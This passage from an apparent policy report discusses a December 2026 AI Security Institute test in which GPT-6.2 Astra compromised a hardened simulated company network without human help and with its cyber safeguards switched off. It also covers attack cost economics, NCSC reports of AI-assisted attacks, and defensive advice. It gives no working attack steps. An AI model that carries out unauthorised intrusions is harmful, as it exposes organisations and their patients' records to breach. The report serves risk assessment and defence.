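A recent test suggests that stronger models affect both sides of the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes attacks on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has strong security controls, and its designers planted no way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

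Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to the AI Security Institute, no model had completed its smaller, weakly defended test network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack:

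- **The models' cyber safeguards were off.** A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face them. OpenAI's own agents did not when they attacked Hugging Face.
- **No security team was defending the network.** A large bank has staff who might notice an intruder within five hours. The dental practice does not, so for small organisations this condition is fairly realistic.
- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** The $168 therefore does not cover the full cost of breaking in from outside.

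The test did not directly measure attacks through open gateways or leaked keys, since the models had to find harder routes. But if $168 is enough to attack a well-protected network, attacking a careless one should usually cost less. Lower costs change which victims are worth attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attack in ten succeeds. If each attempt takes $20,000 of an expert's time, an attacker needs to make more than $200,000 from each success. At $168 an attempt, anything over $1,680 is profitable, so a small practice with patients' records becomes a worthwhile target.

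Evidence from real attacks is more recent and less precise. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Cheap open models and ready-made attack software had made familiar weaknesses faster and cheaper to exploit. The NCSC did not say how many attacks it had seen, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

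In the invented example, cheaper attacks increase the benefits of both rules. If breaches doubled to 20,000 a year, Rule A would save $800 million and the break-even point would rise to 1.6%. But models that can break into hardened networks also make a very large cyberattack more likely, which raises *p*. The December result could favour either rule, depending on whether breaches or *p* grows faster, which the test did not measure.

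*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that after the result, the NCSC told IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. This is ordinary security advice, prompted by a test of frontier models, and its timescale is shorter than CISA's three-day deadline. Defenders can use the same models, as the AI Security Institute did in July to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. The dental practice has no engineers to do this, so it would depend on the maker of its assistant, or on a regulator scanning for the open gateway and finding it before an attacker did.
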